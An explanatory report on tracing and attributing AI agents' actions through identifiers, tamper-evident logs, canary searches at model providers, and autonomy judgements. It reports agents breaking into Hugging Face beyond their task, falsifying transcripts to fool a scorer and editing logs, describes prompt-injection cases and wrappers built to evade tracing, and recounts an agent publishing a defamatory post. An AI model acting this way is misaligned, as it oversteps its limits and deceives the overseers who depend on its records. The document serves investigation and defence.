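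A browser update exposed the agents. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while the agents' traffic went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, which suggests a single operator updating a fleet of browsers. Cequence's system scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring. An agent that hides what it is may still be acting for a real customer.

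Behaviour can also expose an attacker who has disguised their software. Cequence (2026) describes blocking 3.51 million login attempts, 3.09 million of them because the visitors had never set up a normal browser session and did not handle cookies as human visitors do. Akamai found that agents often pause for two or three seconds between mouse actions and move directly to their target, but its model also wrongly flagged people who opened a page, clicked one link and left. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) says that a shopping assistant and an automated fraud operation can behave identically at the checkout. Behaviour may therefore show that a visitor's claimed identity is false without showing who is behind it or what they want.

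Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for the share of deployed agents that identify themselves. Meunier and Major say that most web requests carry no signature, but that includes requests from people's browsers. According to TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind*, Meta's ExternalAgent made up nearly 25% of the top AI agent traffic on DataDome's network in February 2026, and ChatGPT-User 19.1%. Such rankings don't show what share of agents identify themselves, because they leave out any agent that passes undetected as a desktop browser.

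### Objections to identifying agents

Privacy is the most serious objection to agent identifiers. If an agent books someone's travel and pays their bills, a record of its actions reveals details of that person's life. *IDs for AI Systems* compares the risk to that of cookies, since companies could track a long-running agent from site to site. Governments could force agent companies to identify their users. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that losing anonymity can endanger people and hinder whistleblowing.

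Supporters reply that linking an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the link. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers share customer details in criminal investigations. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests giving most officials only totals or records without names, and requiring a compelling reason or an outside adjudicator's approval before anyone sees a named record. Meunier and Major advise that a key should represent a company or a role, and warn that tying one to an individual exposes personal information.

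These measures would limit the damage, but somebody still has to keep the list that connects agents to people, and a thief or a government could obtain it. An agent that works for one person is also hard to anonymise, because anyone who learns whose it is can connect its whole history to them. Changing keys doesn't solve this under Web Bot Auth, because the agent keeps the same address so that sites can recognise it, and they can also use that address to track it.

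Identifiers could also help attackers choose victims. Someone who obtained the logs could look for agents that handle valuable business, find out which sites they visit often, and plant hidden instructions there. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open how to defend against this. Giving each session a fresh identifier would make it harder to piece together an agent's visits, but it would also make it harder for a site to recognise an agent that had caused trouble before.

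Bad actors can also refuse to take part. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. An agent can also abandon one address and set up another. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that services could require IDs for the riskiest actions, such as large payments. For other actions, it recommends still admitting agents without IDs, though services could limit how fast they make requests. Requiring IDs for every action would shut out people who run agents on their own machines, with no company to issue an ID. For these people, the paper suggests an automated service that would issue IDs much as Let's Encrypt issues certificates to websites.

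Criminals could also get an ID from an automated service, so having one would be little evidence of the holder's good character. If most honest agents had IDs, investigators could still check those agents quickly and spend their time on the rest. To trace an agent without an ID to its source, investigators depend largely on model providers' records.

### What a missing or invalid identifier should count for

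A request without a signature reveals almost nothing about its sender. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a machine, or whether anyone is hiding. A missing signature is more informative when the site has other knowledge, for example that an agent's maker signs every request. An unsigned request under that agent's name then probably came from an impostor, although a badly configured intermediary might have removed the signature. Even then, the missing signature is only evidence against the claimed identity and doesn't show who else sent the request.

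An invalid signature is stronger evidence that something is wrong. Forgery can cause one, but so can expiry, a badly set clock, or an intermediary that rewrote part of the message. The site shouldn't attribute the request to the address named in it, but it needs more evidence than the failed check before calling the request an attack.

Sometimes the site can't complete the check, perhaps because the server with the key file is down. Meunier and Major want sites to record this as "unverified" rather than "invalid". One broken server can make every agent that depends on it unverifiable at many sites at once. If sites blocked unverified agents automatically, someone could shut out a competitor's agents by knocking its server offline.

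Websites can limit the harm from these mistakes by asking for more proof only where an impostor could do serious damage. Cequence recommends reserving extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits from mid-October, 85% involved reading pages or comparing products, so most visits would not trigger these checks.

A victim can use a valid signature to decide whom to call first. *IDs for AI Systems* warns against treating an ID as the only evidence or as conclusive, because an attacker could act under someone else's ID and leave an innocent user to prove that the system was wrong. If the deletion at 2:14 carried the property company's signature, the host would have good reason to suspend the signing key and phone the company, but not yet to accuse Dana.

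## Action logs and how far they can be trusted

When the host phones the property company about the deletion, the company has to find out what Dana told the agent, what the agent read and what it then did. Most of this should be in the action log, a time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, model calls, tool calls and results. But the software that runs the agent usually writes this log, and the deployer usually stores it. The log may have gaps, and the people or agents under suspicion may have been able to change it.

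### What a log needs to contain

Ezell and colleagues divide the information investigators need into three categories:

- **Activity logs.** These contain the system prompt (the standing instructions that come with every use of the agent), the operator's messages, any outside content the agent read, the model's written reasoning and its outputs, each with a time and a session. Ezell and colleagues want a separate record for every component, because the code between the model and its tools can also cause a failure.
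- **System documentation and access.** This covers the exact model version, its settings and a history of changes to the model and the software around it.
- **Tool information.** Investigators need to know what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, which credential gave it access, and what state the tool was in before and after.

The developer has the model's documentation and change history, but sometimes only the user knows which accounts and permissions they gave the agent. In Dana's case, the host would know what the table contained before the deletion.

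The history of changes to an agent's settings can matter as much as its messages. If someone expanded the agent's permissions from merging to deleting the evening before the incident, investigators would want to know whose login was used.

A log can also record every action but omit important details. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites a draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard on agent authorisation. The draft's minimum fields for an audit record include the action requested but not its particulars, such as the recipient of an email. A log that met this minimum could show that an agent deleted records at 2:14, but not which records or how many.

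### Finding where an instruction came from

Here is an invented log of the night in question:

| Time | Origin | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 01:50 | Configuration | Database tool permits merging and deleting |
| 01:52 | Operator | From Dana's login: merge duplicate tenant records |
| 02:06 | Outside content | Letter uploaded by a tenant, with its full text |
| 02:12 | Model output | Plan to delete the whole tenant table |
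| 02:14 | Tool call | Delete 40,000 records with the agent's database key; host confirms |

An investigator would work backwards from the deletion to the first entry that calls for it. If the letter contains hidden text telling AI systems to empty the table, an outsider probably hijacked the agent. If the letter is about a broken boiler and nothing before 02:12 mentions deletion, the idea first appears in the agent's own plan, which suggests that the agent acted independently. A further message from Dana's login at 02:09 telling the agent to clear the table would suggest that a user directed the deletion. If the host recorded the deletion but the agent's log has no tool call at 02:14, either someone used a copied key or the log is missing an entry.

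This works only if the software labels each piece of text when it arrives. Ezell and colleagues note that the code around a model may combine the system prompt, the user's message and material from tools into a single input. If the log keeps only the combined text, investigators may struggle to tell Dana's words from the tenant's. Even a correct label shows only how the text arrived. Somebody else could have used Dana's login, and an employee could have uploaded the letter.

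An instruction can also come from another agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the message board that OpenAI's agents used in the July attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks the agents may have treated requests and assignments posted there as instructions. Of 30 agent runs it picked at random, nine received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. A log that labelled such messages only as outside content could make this look like a hijacking, although no outsider was involved.

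The names on the messages were not fully reliable either. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and one agent admitted to impersonating another by accident. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but METR found one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Missing log entries can leave the cause of even a well-known incident unknown. In 2025 researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Public advisories described the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. But Ezell and colleagues point out that to learn why Copilot complied, outsiders would need the email as Copilot received it, as well as Copilot's reasoning and outputs. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a genuine request, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

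### Hash chains

Deployers can make later changes to a log visible by linking its entries with hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from text. The same text always gives the same code, and in practice any change to the text gives a different one. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces the idea of chaining hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

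In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's code from the entry's own text and the code of the entry before it. With three entries from Dana's log, and invented codes much shorter than real ones, the chain might look like this:

| Entry | Text | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana's message: merge duplicates | none | a41f |
| 2 | Full text of the tenant's letter | a41f | 7c09 |
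| 3 | Delete 40,000 records | 7c09 | e2b8 |

Suppose someone later removes the hidden instruction from entry 2. Recalculating that entry's code gives, say, 15d3, but entry 3 still refers to 7c09. The mismatch shows that the log has changed, though not who changed it or what the letter originally contained. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain, because entry 3 would refer to a code no longer in the log.

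No entry follows the last one to reveal a change to it. Somebody could delete entry 3, and the first two would still match. Anyone able to rewrite the whole log could also edit entry 2 and recalculate every code after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, says that only a copy of the latest code held elsewhere would reveal such a rewrite. If the host had received the code e2b8 at 2:15, the host would notice if the property company later produced a log ending in a different code.

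A hash chain doesn't protect against entries that were false or missing from the start. If the logging software recorded the letter as blank, or never recorded it at all, all the codes would still match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach it. Zhao therefore treats integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries, and completeness as separate questions that need separate evidence.

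### Comparing the log with outside records

To find false or missing entries, investigators need a second record that the agent and its software could not write to. *Hearsay* (2026) proposes using a separate process to record every request the agent's software sends to the model and every reply it gets back. A program then compares this record with the agent's log, treating anything missing from the log as an omission and anything found only in the log as invented or rewritten.

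The comparison is automatic because the examiners in the *Hearsay* experiments answered no better when they received the outside record along with the log. Most of what they cited from the outside record was the agent's own words. A better record doesn't help much if its readers still rely on the agent's explanation.

What the second record shows depends on where in the system it is made. A record of model calls would not show commands that a thief typed directly into the database with a copied key. The host's log would show those commands but not the letter, so the company needs both to cover all four explanations.

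Zhao works through an invented case with three records, each written by a different system. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation under an employee's account, and the mail gateway shows that the email went out. But the server that issues approvals has no record of one for that email. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim, although the employee may still have wanted to send it. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the hour in question, and Zhao's verdict is "undecidable".

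Under Zhao's rules, a claim about many actions is easier to disprove than to support. Dana says she only ever told the agent to merge. One authentic message from her ordering a deletion would prove her wrong. A log without such a message supports her only if the company can show that the log contains everything she sent.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July attack shows how hard it can be to work from agents' logs even when the owner cooperates. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

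The team worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. By matching the transcripts to the messages, they could often work out which agent had written a message and which agents had read it.

For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR traced a sample of messages to their authors and found that most were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR then sampled another 100 messages and found a likely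 source for 99. METR concluded that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Some transcripts still had gaps where an agent's environment had reset, and others seemed to end early.

METR discovered only on its third visit, when it had a larger set of transcripts, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, written to fool an automated scorer on the mistaken assumption that it would read them. All the falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

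Agents also commonly edited or deleted log files they could reach. This didn't affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those separately, though separate recording didn't keep out false entries. The message board was less secure, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks agents probably hadn't altered much, but it had no transcripts from those last days to check.

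The transcripts were also too long for three people to read. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. Sol left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, for example, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught one. METR's counts of visible events, such as messages sent, are therefore more dependable than its descriptions of what agents were trying to do.

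OpenAI also limited what METR could investigate. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The agreement didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. METR could interview staff, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth, but it couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. METR therefore couldn't test whether the model would behave the same way in different circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators need to be able to run every model involved.

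Finally, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report. A similar right had much more effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which did not concern an incident. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

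METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, which harsh treatment might do, affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions in the July report. It stands by its conclusions, but readers have to rely on METR's word because OpenAI hasn't released the transcripts.

### An agent's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can suggest a motive that their actions alone don't make clear. METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face break-in during the busiest hour. The break-in looked like an attempt to steal answers, but the model marked 97 of the agents as interested in the scorer, the program they expected to grade them. It marked 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, so many agents seemed to have both motives. METR didn't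 have time to check these labels closely.

The agents' reasoning also helps distinguish misunderstanding from knowing disobedience. They often wrote that the attack fell outside their task. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." That is hard to read as an honest mistake about what OpenAI had authorised.

Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its actions. They also cite a 2025 study in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, which could lead the models to hide such behaviour. Anthropic relied too heavily on written reasoning when it first explained its own incidents.

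METR searched for agents that had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer would read their actions but not their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. The result is reassuring about these transcripts, but it may not hold for models trained differently or for agents that expect someone to read their reasoning.

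Investigators can give an agent's written reasoning more weight when other records confirm it. If Dana's agent wrote that it had found an instruction in a letter to empty the table, they could look for the instruction in the letter. If the agent wrote that all 40,000 records were duplicates, they could check the host's backup. But if the agent wrote only that Dana would want the records gone, that would be poor evidence against her, because it could have been guessing.

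### How long to keep logs

The details that make a log useful to investigators also make it intrusive. Tenants' letters may mention illness or debts, and a complete log would keep a copy of every letter the agent read. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete logs for an initial period and extend it if investigators need more time. They suggest keeping logs longer when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. They also suggest including only redacted versions in incident reports.

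According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. The longer period helps only if someone notices the breach before the records are deleted. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, though they think strict eligibility rules could reduce some kinds of misuse.

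The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet. An amending law published on 24 July 2026, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that merges tenant records would probably not count as high-risk, so the property company may have no duty under the Act to keep its logs even then. The Act also doesn't guarantee that a high-risk system's logs will contain what an investigator needs. Zhao notes that it requires these systems to be able to record events automatically but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

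Deployers can reduce the conflict by erasing the contents of old entries while keeping proof that the entries existed. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted contents after the retention period but keeps the hashes and the outcome of each decision, so the chain can still be verified. A year after the incident, the property company could still prove that its agent had opened a file at 02:06 and deleted the records at 02:14, but nobody could check whether the letter contained the hidden instruction.

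## Tracing an unidentified agent through its model provider

Suppose a week after the deletion, the property company's tenants start receiving emails demanding unpaid rent. The sender answers questions within seconds at any hour, so it is probably an AI agent, but it carries no identifier and writes from a throwaway address. If the agent calls a hosted model, the conversation is somewhere in the provider's logs.

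Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol in which an authorised party places a distinctive signal, which they call a canary, in content that the agent will read. The provider then searches the logs from around that time for the canary.

### How a trace works

In the rent case, a trace would go like this:

1. A police cybercrime unit answers one of the emails in a tenant's name and mentions a made-up payment reference, R7K29QX4.
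2. The unit notes the time and sends it, with the reference, to every provider that takes part, because it doesn't know which one hosts the model.
3. Each provider searches the text that customers sent to its models around that time. If the agent's software passed the reply on to the model, the reference is in the log of one session, next to the account.
4. The provider that finds the session can warn the operator or suspend the account. If the law allows, it can also give the account details to the police.

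If an agent doesn't accept messages, the authorised party has to plant canaries where the agent will probably go next, with a trigger that records when the agent reads them. This is easier if the agent keeps harassing one person or is working through a company's staff list than if its targets only resemble each other. Security firms such as Thinkst already sell decoys meant to catch agents (*Getting Agents to tell on themselves*, 2026). Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully test planting canaries for agents whose next move is uncertain.

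Text that the agent has already read can serve as a canary if it is unusual enough, so planting one isn't always necessary. When the database host confirmed the deletion at 2:14, it might have returned a unique transaction number. The host could ask the model provider to search for that number. A match in the property company's own account would suggest that its agent was involved, while a match in a stranger's account would suggest that someone else's agent was using a copied key. If there is no match, a thief may have typed the commands by hand, or an agent's software may never have shown the number to the model.

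Chocron and colleagues argue that the authorised party has to supply the signal, because watermarks and fingerprints in a model's output can identify the model but not the customer. But the logs they describe also contain outputs, so an unusual sentence from one of the rent demands might work just as well, unless the operator's software reworded it before sending.

### Exact strings and task-relevant meaning

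A lexical canary is a string, such as the payment reference, that the provider finds by exact match. A semantic canary is a pattern of meaning, style or structure, and the provider needs a classifier to find it. The paper's examples include a person who keeps adding asides in brackets and a web page with a countdown and a warning that only three items are left.

An operator who expects someone to try to trace the agent can put a program, which the paper calls a wrapper, between the model and the outside world. The wrapper might delete anything that looks like a code, or paraphrase every message. Either method could easily remove a random reference, which the agent doesn't need for its work.

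The authorised party can instead use canaries that the agent needs for its task. A scam agent has to follow its victim's mood and concerns to keep their trust, so a wrapper that removed these from every message would make the agent's replies nonsensical. Exact strings can also be useful to an agent. For example, an agent breaking into a network needs filenames to navigate it.

However, a wrapper could defeat useful exact strings. It could replace each filename with an invented one and swap the original back in when the agent asks to open the file. The agent would lose very little, and the planted name would never reach the provider. Replacing a victim's mood in this way would be much harder. The wrappers in the experiments deleted or paraphrased text, so the results don't show how well the protocol would work against substitution.

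### The matching rule

One random string is enough when the operator isn't trying to hide. When the operator might be, Chocron and colleagues use several canaries. The authorised party lists *n* canaries that would look natural in the setting and inserts *k* of them, chosen at random. A session counts as a match if the provider finds at least *m* of the *k*.

Suppose the operator knows the whole list and removes *r* of the *n* items from everything the agent reads. The operator doesn't know which *k* are in use. If *X* is the number of those that the removals happen to hit, then

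P(X = x) = C(k, x) × C(n − k, r − x) / C(n, r),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The operator escapes if fewer than *m* canaries survive, which means that *X* is at least k − m + 1.

In the paper's example, the list has 50 canaries, the authorised party uses 25, and a match requires 18. An operator who removes eight canaries escapes only if all eight are among the 25, which has a probability of 25/50 × 24/49 × … × 18/43, or about 0.2%. (The paper's approximation gives 0.38%.) But an operator who removes 20 would escape about 93% of the time. Lowering the match threshold, *m*, to five would make that escape impossible, since at least five of the 25 would remain. The protocol therefore works only if removing canaries disadvantages the agent, or if the threshold is low enough to tolerate many removals.

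A low threshold causes false matches. Suppose a provider has 10,000 unrelated sessions in a one-minute window and 100,000 in a ten-minute window, and each canary appears by chance in 1% of them, independently of the others. The traffic figures are invented, but 1% is one of the error rates Chocron and colleagues tuned their detectors to.

| Canaries required | Chance that one unrelated session matches | Chance of at least one false match in 1 minute | In 10 minutes |
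|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 1,020 | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 101,500 | 9% | 63% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 3 of 10 | 1 in 8,800 | 68% | almost 100% |

Requiring one more canary reduces false matches here far more than shortening the window does. Planting more canaries without raising the threshold makes false matches more likely, as the last row shows, because an unrelated session has more chances to reach three. The real figures could be worse because patterns often occur together, as when a writer who sounds urgent may well sound angry too.

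A random string largely avoids the problem. A case-sensitive string of eight random letters and digits has about 218 trillion possible values, so a chance match is very unlikely even in a long window.

### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. These are some of their results for semantic canaries:

| Setting | Canaries required | Sessions detected, text unchanged | Sessions detected after paraphrasing | False matches |
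|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 7 of 20 | about 100% | over 97% | about 1% |
| Web pages | 3 of 5 | about 100% | 82% | none in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking exercises | 1 of 5 | 100% | 100% | near zero |

**Conversations.** A language model wrote the chats and forum threads, which included scams, harassment and ordinary customer service. Exact strings identified nearly every session when the agent's software did not change the text. After a second model paraphrased the messages, only about 20% of the strings survived according to the paper's main account, but around 60% according to an appendix. The paraphraser was told to keep reference codes, so an operator who wanted them gone could presumably remove more of the strings.

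Semantic canaries worked well in chats, but a 1% false-match rate is high for this kind of search because it would produce about 100 false matches among 10,000 unrelated sessions. The provider would rank the candidates by how well they matched, and staff would review the best ones before acting. Each chat also had to fit 20 canaries into only six messages, which a suspicious operator might notice. Forum threads are longer and contain more accidental matches. To keep false matches at 1% there, 13 of the 20 canaries had to match, and detection fell to about 73%.

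A smaller experiment, *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, used 200 synthetic chats and a simple keyword detector. When a match required two canaries, planting three instead of two raised detection after paraphrasing from 47.5% to 78.5%, with no false matches in 200 other chats. Requiring all three cut detection to 32%. Planting a spare canary therefore helps when paraphrasing is likely to destroy one.

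The researchers inserted canaries into 10,000 real web pages. Many web agents simplify a page before showing it to the model, which can remove a canary unintentionally. When a language model selected the important content, it kept a made-up book number in the visible text 84.5% of the time and a hidden form field only 1.5% of the time. There were no false matches in about 7,000 pages, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 2,300, or four false matches in 10,000 sessions.

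In a hacking exercise, an agent running on a small open-weight model tried to break into 15 purpose-built websites. One wrapper was set up to remove the exact strings, called canaries, that the researchers had planted. With this wrapper, the agent's successes fell from 23 of 45 attempts to four. The wrapper still let through 77% of the canaries in filenames and half of those in hidden form fields.

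Those failures are the best evidence that hiding from a trace can ruin an agent's work. The evidence is weaker for semantic canaries. With five in place, paraphrasing lowered the agent's success rate only from 42% to 31%. Paraphrasing didn't prevent detection, but an attacker might accept that drop in success if a better wrapper offered some chance of escape.

**Search time.** Chocron and colleagues timed searches for exact strings in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. The time grew in proportion to the number of sessions and roughly halved when they searched tokens, the numbered pieces of text that models process, instead of characters. A provider searches only the sessions in the window, so old logs don't add to the search time, and it can divide the work among many machines. Semantic canaries require more work because the provider has to run a classifier on every session in the window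 and keep the necessary data ready. The timing test didn't cover semantic canaries, and its largest collection was probably small compared with a major provider's traffic.

### Agents that a search can miss

The protocol doesn't cover operators who run their own models. Chocron and colleagues expect many attackers to keep using hosted models because these are more capable, and they cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's Claude Code. But Hugging Face ran an open-weight model locally in July, and an attacker could do the same.

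Operators can also spread an agent's calls across several providers, and one attacker has combined Claude Code with an OpenAI model. If a match requires three of five canaries, and two providers receive two each while a third receives one, none of them will report a match. The providers would have to pool their partial results, which means sharing information about sessions that mostly belong to innocent customers.

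If the agent has already stopped, as the one at PocketOS had, investigators cannot give it anything new to read. They would depend on text the agent had already read or written, and on the provider still having the log.

The protocol also assumes that the provider is honest, searches properly and doesn't warn its customer. A provider that wanted to protect a large customer, or that operated in a country hostile to the investigators, could answer that it found nothing, and the authorised party would have no way to check.

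A search of customer accounts would probably have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them itself. If OpenAI had also agreed to search its research transcripts, a string that Hugging Face planted on 11 July might have connected the two companies nine days earlier.

### What a match shows

A match shows that text containing the canary reached a model through a particular account. It doesn't show intent, and if an outsider had hijacked the agent, the trace would lead to the hijacker's victim. Chocron and colleagues accept this and say it should affect what people do after the match.

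The account may also belong to someone whose AI key was stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists, probably affiliates of the ShinyHunters group, who stole AI keys during several intrusions. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. If the retailer had planted a canary, it would have matched the key owner's account.

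### Who may ask for a search

Under this protocol, victims would report to an authorised party, such as a law-enforcement agency or a company registered with the provider, which would decide whether to start a trace. Victims could not send requests to the provider directly. This restriction would keep the number of searches manageable and prevent anyone with a grudge from using a trace to identify a stranger.

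Authorised parties could misuse it too. A government could plant a string on an opposition group's website and ask the provider whose agents had read it. Semantic canaries are riskier because they can be topics or opinions. A request for sessions in which a particular protest keeps coming up would identify people who cared about the protest as well as agents that had read a planted text.

Chocron and colleagues propose that providers authenticate each request and keep a record for auditors. Requesters would need a legitimate interest and have to follow a clear policy and legal process. The provider would review the result before revealing a name or acting against an account. These safeguards would make secret misuse harder, but they offer little protection where the government also controls the courts and the auditors. Providers could reduce the risk further by requiring newly generated random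 strings wherever they would work, because these can't describe anyone's opinions.

US courts are considering a similar problem with geofence warrants, which police use to find the phones that were in an area at a certain time. Police normally identify a suspect before they ask a court for permission to search, as Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* explains, but they use a geofence warrant to find one. A canary search also starts without a suspect and covers records of many uninvolved people.

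In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained geofence location data from Google. The dispute concerned only a few hours of data, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), so police may need a warrant for a canary search even if it covers only a short period. The justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was sufficiently justified and specific, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. A canary search could be easier to defend than a geofence because it looks for one random string and should return only sessions that contain it. But the provider still has to search the text of everyone's sessions, and courts may consider that text more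 private than a phone's location.

### When the provider finds the account first

Providers also look for misuse without waiting for a victim to report it. Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to run phishing, sort stolen data and rebuild malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, including ministries, embassies and makers of drone parts.

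A provider can read the plans, target lists and failed attempts, which no single target could see in full, and it can warn organisations that haven't noticed an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that, after detecting a campaign in September 2025, the company spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. This didn't require any authorised party to plant anything.

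But monitoring only works if the provider recognises something suspicious in the logs. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent instructed to stop customers from cancelling. It discovers that guilt-inducing messages work and sends more and more of them. Each message might look like ordinary customer service to the provider, while the customers feel harassed. A trace starts from their complaint, so it could find an agent that monitoring missed.

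Monitoring is better than a canary at finding an operator's other accounts. WDEZ reports that Anthropic attributed more than 3,500 accounts to operators linked to Alibaba, who were allegedly copying Claude's abilities to improve a rival model. A canary in one session would have led to only one of those accounts, and suspending it alone would have left thousands running. To find the others, the provider would have had to compare payment details, network addresses and patterns of use.

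## Telling an autonomous agent from a directed or impersonated one

Investigators can use a provider's records to find an account, but its owner may still insist that the agent acted alone. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, had to judge such a claim with almost no records. An account called crabby-rathbun, using the name MJ Rathbun, had offered the project a small performance improvement on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Shambaugh recognised it as an AI agent's work and closed the request. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

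The post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented facts. For days nobody said whose agent it was, and the account kept submitting code to other projects. According to The Decoder, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. Shambaugh considered whether the agent had written the attack unprompted, its operator had ordered it, or a person had been posing as an agent.

### The evidence in the MJ Rathbun case

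Shambaugh published the investigation in a series of posts called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Public GitHub data showed that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh also looked for a daily rhythm in the activity, but much of it consisted of replies to other people, so the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake.

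The fourth post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, includes the operator's statement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents, and had its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could have seen all of its work. The operator described sending short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line among these denials reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably because the operator left out a "not".

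The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, a file describing the personality it should adopt. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down." It contained no instructions to attack anyone and no attempt to disable the model's safety training.

The clues differ in which explanations they help to separate:

| Clue | Does it count against a human impostor? | Does it separate an autonomous agent from a directed one? |
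|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of activity, day and night | Strongly | Hardly, since a directed agent would also keep working |
| Research and long posts produced too fast for manual work | Strongly, unless the person was pasting from a chatbot | Hardly |
| Prose typical of AI, unlike the operator's misspelt and wandering statement | Somewhat | Hardly, since an agent would write an ordered attack in the same style |
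| The SOUL.md file | Somewhat, if it is genuine | It favours autonomy, because it helps explain unprompted retaliation |
| The operator's denial | Somewhat | It favours autonomy, but the operator had a reason to lie |
| A later apology and no further attacks | Hardly | It favours autonomy over deliberate trolling |
| Six days of silence, then an anonymous admission | Hardly | It favours direction |

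Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent was autonomous, a 20% chance that it was directed and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are judgements, with no calculation shown. The 20% includes the possibility that the operator expected the attack and approved it without suggesting it.

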